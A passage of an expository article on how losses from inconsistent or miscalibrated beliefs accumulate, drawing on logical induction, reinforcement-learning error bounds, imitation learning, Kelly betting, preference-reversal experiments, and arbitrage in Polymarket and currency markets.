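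Some exploitation is therefore permitted. Suppose that each day the agent prices two claims about a new computer program, that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. At most one can be true. If the two prices always added up to $1.02, a trader could sell the agent both tickets and make at least 2 cents on each pair. A trader with a limited budget might have to wait for old bets to settle before making new ones, but its total profit would eventually exceed any limit. The agent must therefore learn to price such pairs consistently, even before it can run the programs, though it may get any finite number of them wrong.

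The same reasoning covers errors that cause only expected losses. If the agent kept pricing claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 12 cents, a trader could sell it such tickets for digits far out in the sequence and make an average of about 2 cents on each. A logical inductor's price for these claims approaches 10 cents if there is no quick way to predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the theory, argues more generally that a clever trader could exploit any quickly computable pattern that the prices failed to reflect.

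The total loss to each trader after T trades has a fixed cap, but nobody knows in advance how high it is. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because it uses computing resources inefficiently and its good properties hold only in the limit or with "poor convergence bounds". A trader with more computing power than the logical induction criterion allows for could still keep making money.

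*Logical Induction* also proves that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether an agent meets the criterion. An agent could therefore set absurd prices every day for a million years, lose money to any trader who exploited them, and still be a logical inductor because of its later prices.

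## Losses when nobody is attacking

An agent whose decisions affect one another can lose as much on its own as it would to a trader who found and exploited its mistakes, because it acts on its mistaken estimates and has to continue from wherever they lead. How fast its losses grow depends mainly on how each mistake affects later decisions.

### Coherence over time

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) explains what coherence means for an agent that plans ahead. It starts with a program that stores Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. If places 4, 5 and 6 in the program's memory hold 3, 5 and 11, at least one entry is wrong, since 3 + 5 is 8. This is clear without checking the rest of the memory. Wentworth calls a set of stored values coherent if every small part of it obeys the rule that connects its entries.

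He applies the same idea to a game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player chooses one of four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1, and only the final number counts towards the score. A good player works out the value of every number at every turn, meaning the best final score still reachable from it. The four operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value of 23 on turn 5 must equal the highest value any of those numbers has on turn 6. If every value follows this rule, and the values at the end match the scores, a player who always moves to the number with the highest value gets the best possible score.

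The rule doesn't depend on the scores, so it can expose faulty values even if nobody knows what the agent wants. Wentworth applies it to a circle of preferences, in which an agent gives up a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. These choices fit the rule only if the agent values all three equally. He concludes that an agent with enough such circles isn't maximising any meaningful utility function over final outcomes. He limits the claim to final outcomes because, as Bales noted, a utility function over every step along the way can fit any behaviour.

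Wentworth expects a similar result for values that are only nearly consistent, but he doesn't work it out. The mathematics already exists for the Bellman equation, a more general form of his rule that also counts rewards along the way. In this equation, today's value equals today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's value, assuming the agent takes the best available action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99, a dollar tomorrow is worth 99 cents today, and a dollar a day forever is worth $100.

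### From one cent to two dollars

Suppose an agent's estimated values violate the Bellman equation by at most δ in every situation, and let E be the largest gap between any estimated value and the true one. Today's estimate is within δ of today's reward plus the discount factor γ times tomorrow's estimate. Tomorrow's estimate is off by at most E, which discounting shrinks to γE. Picking the best action doesn't add to the error, because if several numbers are each off by at most E, so is the highest of them. So E ≤ δ + γE, which rearranges to E ≤ δ/(1 − γ). If δ is 1 cent and γ is 0.99, no estimate is off by more than $1.

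How much an error grows depends on the rule that connects the values. In the Fibonacci program, each new entry is the sum of the previous two, so their errors add up too. If the program kept calculating from the entry in place 6, which is 3 too high, the entry in place 20 would be 1,830 too high.

The agent then always takes the action that looks best by its estimates. Each estimate is within a cent of the chosen action's reward plus the discounted next estimate, so by the same argument it is within $1 of what the agent will actually earn. The best possible earnings are at most $1 above the estimate and the agent's actual earnings are at most $1 below it, so the agent loses at most $2, or 2δ/(1 − γ) in general. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) uses this bound to check how far a computed strategy can be from the best one.

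The loss in this invented example comes very close to the limit. An agent works in job A, which pays nothing, and could move at any time to job B, which pays 2 cents a day forever and is therefore worth $2. The agent values each job at $1. The equation gives 0 + 0.99 × $1 = 99 cents for job A and 2 cents + 99 cents = $1.01 for job B, so each estimate is off by a cent. Since the agent values the jobs equally, it may stay in job A forever and lose $1.98, which is the $2 value of job B discounted by a day for the move.

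At γ = 0.99, a loss of 2 cents every day forever has a present value of $2, so the bound amounts to a loss of 2δ per decision. The bound grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 days here. At γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 days and the bound is $20. The same holds without discounting when the number of decisions is fixed. *CC-AOS* (2026) proves this for problems in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue. The loss is at most twice the sum of the errors across steps, so an error of 1 cent at each of 100 steps costs at most $2.

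The size of the errors in an agent's values matters less than whether the errors are consistent with one another. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that overrates every situation by exactly $1 violates the Bellman equation by 1 cent everywhere, but it still makes every decision correctly because the error raises the value of every option equally. Unrelated errors of $1 can mislead the agent again every day. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) includes a bound on the loss when each value is known only to be within ε of the truth. The loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which comes to $198 for errors of $1.

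The bounds also assume that the error is small in every situation the agent could reach. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) gives a general form in which an additional constant C multiplies the error. If someone has checked the estimates only on a sample of situations, and the agent's choices take it outside that sample, the checks may be of little use.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning is a well-studied case of this. A learner watches an expert drive a car, for instance, and learns to predict what the expert would do in each situation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses only recordings of the expert. The learner's mistakes then take it into situations that the recordings don't cover, because the expert never got into them.

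Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that when a learner imitates an expert imperfectly, its extra cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of steps when the expert is choosing the actions. Over T steps, the learner's expected total cost is then at most T²ε more than the expert's. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that limit is 10.

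Some problems reach this limit. A learner driving a road with 100 bends might make all its mistakes at the first bend, where it goes wrong one time in ten. That averages one mistake per 1,000 bends. If a mistake there takes it off the road, so that it gets every other bend wrong too, it has a 10% chance of losing all 100 bends, which is an expected loss of 10. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the bends, the expected loss would be about 5, because a mistake halfway along spoils only the second half.

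If the learner can recover, the loss is far smaller. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define u as the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They show that the learner's extra loss is at most uTε. If a mistake affects only the bend where it happens, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If the car needs five bends to get back on the road, the bound is 0.5. If the car ends up in a ravine, u is about 100 and the bound is 10 again.

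In this bound, ε must be the learner's error rate while the learner itself is driving. To keep that rate low, Ross and colleagues devised DAgger, a training method in which the learner drives and the expert records the right action for each situation the learner encounters. The learner retrains on all the records collected so far, drives again, and repeats this for a number of rounds that grows nearly in proportion to T. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

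The loss can't keep growing in proportion to T², because a learner can't get more than T steps wrong. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Matti Kääriäinen for a program that continues a sequence, using its last output as its next input. In effect, one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake puts them right. With ε = 0.001, the program averages 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, 47 times the 0.1 it would average if each step were independent. In 10,000 steps it averages about 4,750, far fewer than the 100,000 that T²ε would give. Once T is much larger than 1/ε, the loss grows in proportion to T again, but at one mistake every two steps instead of one in 1,000.

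### When the squared term disappears

Later work found that the T² growth isn't inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many recordings of the expert a learner needs. In the standard analysis, the error rate at each step shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of recordings, so the total loss scales as T²/n. A learner would therefore need a hundred times as many recordings to do equally well on a task ten times as long.

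Foster and colleagues looked at whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The chance that the learner and the expert disagree somewhere in a run is then the same whichever of them is driving, since until the first disagreement both would have gone the same way. If that chance is p and the most anyone can earn in a run is R, the learner loses at most Rp. They showed that p shrinks as 1/n, however long the run is, if three conditions hold:

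- The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it by the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to the expert's action.
- Some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly.
- The learner uses one set of parameters for all steps, not a separate set for each.

If up to $1 is at stake at each step, R is T and the loss scales as T/n. For a run of 100 steps, the learner needs about a hundredth as many recordings as under the old analysis. If the whole run is worth $1, the number of recordings needed doesn't depend on its length. But when the expert acts partly at random and each step has its own payoff, the number of recordings needed can still grow as T², even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

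The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agree with this. With payoffs scaled so that the expert earned 1 on average, a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game Beamrider did about as well relative to the expert on long runs as on short ones. A program that had to close a series of brackets in the right order lost more as the series got longer. They attribute this to the expert network, which had to be more complex to handle longer series.

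A learner that can't represent the expert's policy, and so errs at a rate of ε per step however many recordings it sees, can still lose in proportion to εT², as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. More data removes the squared growth only because it removes the error. Similarly, the losses of the learners in the previous section stopped growing in proportion to T only because those learners corrected themselves.

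Language models are the most prominent learners of this kind. They train by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, and then write by continuing their own output. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no available model matches the source of the text exactly. It measures error as the squared distance between the model's and the source's distributions over whole texts. In some cases, next-token training chooses a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. For texts of 100 tokens and a best possible error of 0.0001, training could lead to an error of around 0.01.

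The training data contain enough information to avoid this, but extracting it is hard. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that keeps the factor constant but takes an impractical amount of computing. They also prove that no method that adds up a penalty for each token can escape growth in proportion to length. For a simplified family of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor nearly constant, assuming that a standard conjecture in cryptography holds. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number, at the price of more computing. (A later section covers how often AI agents fail on long tasks.)

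### Errors that double

These results all concern choices from a list, such as which word to write. Robots choose continuous quantities, such as how hard to turn a wheel, and their errors can grow much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's error while acting can exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an error of 0.001 doubled at each step, it would exceed 1 after ten steps.

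Small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, one that settles down by itself after a push. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems whose recordings the learner can't tell apart. The way the expert steers one system would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth, predictable rule that imitates the expert closely therefore makes at least one system unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially. In their simulations, doing nothing or steering at random caused larger errors at first than the learned rules did, but those errors stopped growing and ended up smaller.

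Ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert's steering keeps the system stable. Robots can also use action chunking, in which the learner plans several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. This helped in the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends both remedies.

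Action chunking reduces the number of decisions a robot makes, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong, but its benefit doesn't require fewer decisions. A robot that plans four actions at a time makes 25 decisions in 100 steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compared chunking with a learner that still decides at every step but bases each action on an earlier state. In its theoretical analysis, error can grow as 2^T for an ordinary learner, while the delayed learner gets exactly the same reduction as action chunking. In both methods, the learner's latest error doesn't feed straight into its next action.

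A learner could also stop when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that can abstain partway through a run, which is a form of the refusal that protects an agent from a money pump. In the example of the road with 100 bends, a learner that always stopped within five bends of its first mistake would get at most 0.5 bends wrong on average instead of 10, but this helps only if someone else can finish the drive.

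### A leak behind noise

Losses from miscalibration alone do not compound. The forecaster from the first section who pays 52 cents for tickets worth 50 cents on average is in the same position after every purchase, except with slightly less money on average. The expected loss is εT, or $50 after 2,500 tickets. The typical swing from luck is $25 by then, so the forecaster could not reasonably conclude much sooner that something other than luck is to blame.

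As with the learners in the previous section, the time needed grows as 1/ε². If the tickets cost 50.2 cents instead of 52, the loss takes 250,000 tickets to reach twice the typical swing, by which point it totals $500. At ten tickets a day, that would take 68 years. A smaller loss per ticket therefore adds up to a larger total loss before anyone can detect it.

### Choosing one's own stakes

The forecaster with the tickets always buys one at a time. An agent that chooses its bet sizes will bet little when it thinks its advantage is small, so a small error leads to small bets. The well-known Kelly rule, for example, sets each bet at the share of the bettor's wealth that makes that wealth grow fastest over the long run. At even odds, where a winning bet pays as much as a losing one costs, the rule is to bet a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth, where p is the probability of winning.

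Suppose an agent believes it has a 52% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%, and it bets 4% of its wealth each time. One win and one loss together multiply its wealth by 1.04 × 0.96 = 0.9984. On average, the natural logarithm of its wealth falls by 0.0008 per bet, so its median wealth halves in about 870 bets. The agent would still be ahead after 870 bets more than a quarter of the time.

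Average wealth doesn't fall, because even odds are fair for a 50% chance, but a few lucky agents get rich while most get poorer. The harm comes from taking a risk for no reward, and it grows with the square of the bet. An agent whose probability is off by ε bets 2ε of its wealth, so the harm is about 2ε² per bet. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore reduces the harm to a hundredth. With an error of 0.002, typical wealth takes about 87,000 bets to halve.

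When someone else fixes the stakes, the loss is proportional to the error ε. When the agent sets its own stakes, the loss is proportional to ε², because both the size of its bet and its expected loss per dollar are proportional to ε. The sure loss from inconsistent updating grew in proportion to the gap because the exploiter chose the size of the tickets.

An opponent who sets the odds faces the same limit. Suppose an agent believes a 50% chance is 52%, and the opponent sells tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. At 52 cents a ticket, the agent sees no advantage and doesn't buy. At 50 cents it buys, but the opponent makes nothing on average. The opponent's best price is about 51 cents. An agent with $10,000 then spends about $204 on 400 tickets and loses an average of 1 cent on each, or $4 in total. If the agent's error were 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, the opponent's best average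 profit would be 4 cents.

The same error does equal harm to an agent with a real advantage. If its true chance of winning is 55% but it believes the chance is 57%, it bets 14% of its wealth when it should bet 10%. Its growth per bet falls by 0.0008, from 0.0050 to 0.0042, and its typical wealth doubles in about 165 bets instead of 138. It still gets richer, but it falls further and further behind an agent that knows the true chance.

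Both kinds of agent can detect their error by counting wins. An agent that expects to win 52% of 2,500 bets expects 1,300 wins, but will typically get about 1,250, give or take 25. The table shows the position when the shortfall in wins first reaches twice its typical swing:

| Error in the probability | Bets needed | Average loss on $1 tickets | Typical share of wealth that a Kelly bettor loses |
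|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 2,500 | $50 | 86% |
| 0.2 percentage points | 250,000 | $500 | 86% |
| 0.02 percentage points | 25 million | $5,000 | 86% |

A buyer of $1 tickets loses more while waiting for proof of an error when the error is smaller. A Kelly bettor loses the same amount whatever the size of the error, because the smaller loss per bet exactly offsets the longer wait. Both would lose less if they corrected their probabilities sooner, without waiting for strong evidence.

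Losses proportional to the square of the error also occur in the sequential problems from earlier in this section. In *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, Duan and Wainwright (2024) show that if the estimated values break the Bellman equation by at most ε, the loss over T decisions is at most cT³ε² in some problems, where c is a constant. The estimates must already be fairly close to the true values, and the problem must be stable, so that a slightly different action leads to a slightly different future. A small deviation from the best action then causes very little loss, just as a step away from the top of a rounded hill leaves a hiker hardly any lower.

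Duan and Wainwright tested this on a car that must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. They trained it on between 36,000 and 442,000 recorded observations. Errors in the estimates typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, but the car's losses shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, as expected if loss is proportional to ε². Their bound grows with T³, which makes it less useful for long tasks. If c were 1, it would be lower than the ordinary 2Tε only for ε below 2/T², or 0.0002 for 100 decisions.

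The agent stuck in job A doesn't benefit from this. It has only two options, and an error of any size can make it choose the worse one, after which it loses the full difference between them every day.

### Which investors survive

In a financial market, a miscalibrated investor trades with people who may not know about the investor's error. Economists have long asked whether such investors lose their money to better-informed ones and disappear from the market. Milton Friedman's claim that they do is known as the market selection hypothesis.

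Suppose two Kelly bettors trade only with each other on a series of independent events that each have a 50% chance. Ann believes the chance is 50% and Ben believes it is 52%. The price settles between their beliefs, and each event multiplies the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ann's by 1.04 (0.52/0.50) if it happens and by 0.96 (0.48/0.50) if it doesn't. The ratio therefore typically halves every 870 events. It always equals the odds an observer would give Ben's theory against Ann's after seeing the same events, if the observer's starting odds equaled the ratio of Ben's starting wealth to Ann's.

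The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed markets of this kind in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). Among investors who save the same share of their wealth, a Kelly bettor with correct beliefs ends up with nearly all the wealth. But an investor with correct beliefs who departs from the Kelly rule, for example out of caution, can lose out to one with mistaken beliefs whose bets happen to be closer to it, because success in their model depends on how fast an investor's wealth grows rather than on how accurate their beliefs are.

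In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni let investors choose how much to save. If they are equally patient and can trade on every possible event, those who predict accurately survive, and the wealth share of those who persistently predict less well shrinks to zero. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended this result by showing that patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Ben's error costs him 0.0008 per event, so he would outlast Ann if his discount factor were 0.9908 per event and hers were 0.99. Blume and Easley also gave examples in which investors can't trade on every event and the one with mistaken beliefs survives because the mistake leads that investor to save more.

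These results describe what happens eventually. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Hongjun Yan, 2008) calculates how long that takes, using a model with realistic figures for the economy. In the model, investors with a substantial and permanent error could take hundreds of years to lose half their share of the wealth.

In a simplified model, a Kelly investor who misjudges the annual return on shares by e grows more slowly by e²/(2σ²) a year, where σ is the typical yearly swing in the return. If σ is 16%, an investor who expects 1 percentage point too much falls behind by about 0.2% a year, and takes about 355 years to fall to half the wealth of an otherwise identical investor with the right estimate. With an error of 2 points this takes 89 years, and with an error of 5 points it takes 14. The error would also be hard to notice, because a gap of 1 point would take about 1,000 years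 of returns to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross, Wang and colleagues (2006) found that a moderately optimistic investor outlasts one with correct beliefs when both care only about their wealth on a distant final date and are more cautious than a Kelly bettor. Optimism leads the investor to hold more shares, which on average earn more than safe assets. Extreme optimists and pessimists still die out. But investors with mistaken beliefs can affect prices even when they have hardly any wealth left, because they may still hold large bets on rare outcomes.

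## Experiments and markets with people

Economists have tried money pumps on people in laboratories and have added up what traders earn from inconsistent prices in real markets. Most of the laboratory work concerns preference reversal, a pattern that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes a pair of bets that several experiments used. The P bet, which has a high probability of winning, pays $4 in 35 cases out of 36 and loses $1 in the other. The $ bet, which has a large prize, pays $16 in 11 cases out of 36 and loses $1.50 in the other 25. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the P bet over the $ bet but name a higher price for the $ bet.

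Suppose someone values the $ bet at $5 and the P bet at $3 but would rather play the P bet. An exploiter sells this person the $ bet for $5, takes it back in exchange for the P bet, and then buys the P bet for $3. The person ends up with neither bet and $2 poorer, the gap between the two prices.

People can hold to inconsistent prices even when pressed to change them. In a transcript of a Lichtenstein and Slovic interview, the subject prefers bet B but prices it at 400 points and bet A at 550. The experimenter pushes hard for a lower price on A, and the subject answers that this "wouldn't be right". The experimenter then proposes a money pump game, in which the subject would lose 150 points a cycle at those prices.

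### Reversals that cost nothing

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real payoffs, subjects chose the P bet and put a higher price on the $ bet in 32.1% of cases. The opposite inconsistency occurred in only 4.8% of cases. The imbalance helps an exploiter, who can guess in advance which bet a person will overprice.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that subjects in earlier experiments were not trying, because the stakes were low and no one could earn more than $8. In their 1979 experiment, subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet. A random device then made an offer, and the subject sold at the offered price if it was high enough. Under this rule, people do best by naming what the bet is worth to them. Among subjects who received a flat $7, 56% of choices of the P bet conflicted with the prices, compared with 70% among those who played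 for real money.

Repetition alone didn't reduce reversals much either. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel had 84 subjects compete for shares of 2,000 Swiss francs, and 45% of choices of the P bet were reversals. When the subjects repeated the whole set after playing out one of their decisions, the drop in the rate was not statistically significant.

Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-evaluated the experimental data and concluded that incentives do matter. They found that when payments reward truthful answers, a model with stable preferences and random errors fits the data as well as any model could. If they are right, an exploiter can't count on the same money pump working twice, because someone who chose the P bet by mistake might refuse the swap next time.

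### Reversals that cost money

Other experimenters took money from subjects whose choices and prices conflicted. When Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) did this in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, the gaps between the prices narrowed, but reversals did not become much rarer. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, also forced inconsistent subjects through losing cycles of trades and found a stronger effect. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, these subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and continued to do so with new pairs of bets.

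Losses stop growing if the subject stops reversing their choices, for example after noticing that the trades are repeating. A shrinking gap can also cap the loss. If a subject loses $2 in the first cycle and the gap halves after every cycle, total losses never exceed $4. If the gap instead settles at 5 cents, the subject loses 5 cents a cycle for as long as the cycles continue.

People also applied the lesson to choices with no money at stake. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) exposed people to market-like discipline and then gave them hypothetical choices, including lotteries over environmental experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing in these choices too, mainly by lowering their prices for the $ bet. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, summarised by Loomes and colleagues, simply explaining money pumps with made-up examples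 had a similar effect, and subjects also put lower values on long-shot bets in other settings. They seem to have learned something general about overpricing long shots.

### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments explain how people behave in ordinary markets. Few people lose money within minutes through an obvious circle of trades, except to confidence tricksters. Loomes and colleagues think people avoid tricksters mostly by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, rather than by having consistent preferences.

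In ordinary markets, a pricing error loses money only when it changes a trade. Suppose a bet is worth $3.85 to its owner, who asks $6 for it. If the market price is $3, the owner keeps the bet, as someone with accurate prices would, and loses nothing. If the market price is $5, the owner misses a gain of $1.15 and may notice the mistake. Many wrong prices never change a trade, so they can survive for years.

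Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that people's bids were generally consistent with their choices after five rounds of an auction. Loomes and colleagues suspect that imitation explains part of this. In these auctions, the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest one. The announced price is therefore below what most people asked, and anyone who takes it as a hint will ask for less next time. The hint has more effect on the $ bet, because a wider range of prices for it seems reasonable. Reversals would then fade even if nobody learned to be consistent.

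A coffee-mug experiment by Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler supports this suspicion. In repeated second-price auctions among ten people, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered their asking prices, so the usual gap between the two shrank. In ninth-price auctions, buyers bid less over time and sellers asked for more. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to remove such effects. The gap between buying and selling prices still faded, but preference reversal didn't.

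People may do better when they consider many plays at once. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, described the same bets as played 1, 10 or 100 times and found weaker preference reversals over long runs than in single plays. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, let subjects watch the lotteries play out before deciding, which removed the reversals. Both results suggest that the inconsistency can shrink when people see the long run, which someone who takes bets one at a time over several years is not shown.

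In a field experiment with more than 800 subjects, John List and Daniel Millimet found that market experience made people's choices more consistent, according to the abstract reproduced on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2009). But List also found professional sports card dealers who valued a larger set of cards below a smaller one, so experience doesn't remove every inconsistency.

Experiments with small groups of volunteers, usually students, can't settle what happens over thousands of decisions. If none of 40 subjects reverses in the final round, the true rate of reversal among such people could still be as high as 7%, by the usual 95% standard. At a loss of $2 per reversal, that is 14 cents a decision, or $1,400 over 10,000 decisions. A session with forced trades also can't show whether the subjects would have walked away, as most people probably would after losing the first dollar.

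### Mispriced tickets on Polymarket

Traders in real markets have to find people to exploit, pay their own costs and compete with one another. On the prediction market Polymarket, a YES ticket pays $1 if an event happens and a NO ticket pays $1 if it doesn't, so one of each should cost $1 together. In an election with several candidates, one YES ticket on each candidate should also cost $1 in total.

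*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) looked for mispricing in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, with 17,218 possible outcomes. The study averaged each ticket's price from recorded trades and, if nobody traded, kept using the last price for up to two and a half hours. By this measure, 7,051 outcomes had a mispriced pair of YES and NO tickets at least once. Of the 1,578 markets with several outcomes, 662 had prices that failed to add up across the outcomes.

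Inconsistencies between separate markets were much harder to find. The price of a Democratic win in a state, for instance, should match the total price of all the Democratic winning margins in another market. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to screen 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election, and it marked 1,576 as related. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check reduced them to 13. Traders had made about $95,000 from four of them.

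That is a tiny part of the total, which Saguillo and colleagues put at $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from YES and NO tickets on the same outcome, and most of the rest came from tickets on several outcomes in one market. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts together made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total. Some of the big accounts appear to have been automated, given how many orders they placed.

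This method probably overcounts, because it treats an account's purchases within about an hour as parts of one trade. Somebody who buys YES at 40 cents, sees good news and then buys NO at 45 cents has locked in 15 cents, but the two prices may never have been available together, and the trader made that profit by taking a risk that paid off.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a stricter test to markets with several outcomes. Polymarket lets traders convert some sets of tickets into others of equal value. In a race between three candidates, a NO ticket on A and a NO ticket on B are together worth $1 plus a YES ticket on C. If the two NO tickets cost $1.20 together and the YES ticket on C sells for 25 cents, a trader can buy the NO tickets, convert them and sell the YES ticket for an immediate profit of 5 cents.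 Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only if the trader converted tickets within about ten seconds of buying them, or assembled a complete set within ten minutes.

For the same twelve months, they found $291,424, about 1% of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues had found in markets of this type. They left out pairs of YES and NO tickets on a single outcome because Polymarket shows the same orders from both sides. When they replayed a week of order data from May 2026, over 308 million messages, the two sides were exact mirror images apart from 20 glitches in the data feed. The strict test must miss some slower arbitrage, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates. Still, traders' risk-free profits look much smaller than the headline figure.

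Gebele and colleagues estimate a total profit of $1.12 million over the period they studied, with ten accounts taking about three quarters of the profit from conversions. They excluded a burst of trades on one evening in December 2025 because it looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary trading. Three accounts apparently made $381,748 in seven minutes during that burst. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, then fell to 20 cents, and was about 8 cents by early 2026. Losing conversions also became more common. More competition would explain these changes, though the mix of markets also changed.

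Prices reflect the cost of waiting. A trader who finds YES tickets on all the candidates for a total of 98 cents can't convert them, and has to hold them until the result is official. If that takes a year, the return is 2%, and anyone who can earn 4% elsewhere won't buy them. In sampled hours in April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction that traders couldn't convert, and only 36 in the direction they could. Of the 624 episodes they timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, and most of the rest ended within seconds.

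Few opportunities for arbitrage remain in sports betting when traders can act at once. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) checked 3,042 basketball markets and found seven exploitable episodes, with a median length of 3.6 seconds. Some of these may be data-feed glitches like those Gebele and colleagues found.

None of this measures how inconsistent any particular person is. If one trader offers YES at 45 cents and another offers NO at 52, a third can buy both and make 3 cents for certain. The two sellers may each have coherent probabilities and simply disagree, or one of them may have forgotten to cancel an old order. The market as a whole is still incoherent, and the two sellers together lose the 3 cents.

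### Circles of currencies

Triangular arbitrage in currency markets is the nearest real equivalent of the academic's circle of contracts. A trader changes euros into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into euros, and ends with more euros. *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market* (Fenn, Howison and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which a euro buys $1.2065, a dollar buys 115.72 yen and a euro costs 139.60 yen. At these rates, one million euros becomes about 1,000,116.

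Fenn and colleagues used second-by-second prices from the bank HSBC at which a customer could actually have traded. Some earlier researchers had used approximate quotes and found arbitrage opportunities that lasted for many minutes. Over four weeks in October 2005, Fenn and colleagues found more than 10,000 opportunities in each of two groups of three currencies, but 60% lasted a second or less and 95% lasted five seconds or less. Around nine in ten were worth less than a basis point (0.01%), which is $100 on a trade of $1 million.

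A trader must complete three exchanges. If a price moves before the last one goes through, the trader is left holding an unwanted currency, which typically costs about 1.5 basis points to get rid of. Since the average successful circle earned less than half a basis point, a trader who attempted every circle in the yen group would have to complete about 80% of them to break even.

| Yen group, four weeks, €1 million per attempt | Result |
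|---|---|
| Profit if every attempt succeeds | Just under €400,000 |
| Profit if 80% of the attempts at opportunities under a second succeed, and all the longer ones | About €100,000 |
| Fees at €6 per circle, for 17,000 circles | €102,000 |

In the more realistic case, the fees use up the whole profit even before the trader pays for fast computers and connections. Choosing only the larger opportunities lowers the required success rate to 17% in some cases, but the trader must still beat most of the other firms chasing the same prices, month after month.

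The opportunities also became rarer and shorter. In comparable weeks, the number in the yen group fell from 4,220 in 2003 to 2,963 in 2005, and the share that lasted less than a second rose from 40% to 62%. Fenn and colleagues attribute this to the spread of electronic trading. Although T was in the thousands each month, ε was tiny, and a newcomer could expect to earn almost nothing.

### Paying every month

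A gym can profit from a customer's mistake without acting quickly or setting inconsistent prices. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 per visit. With a ten-visit pass, they would have paid $10 per visit, or $43 a month, so they overpaid by at least $27 a month. They lost about $600 on average over the whole membership.

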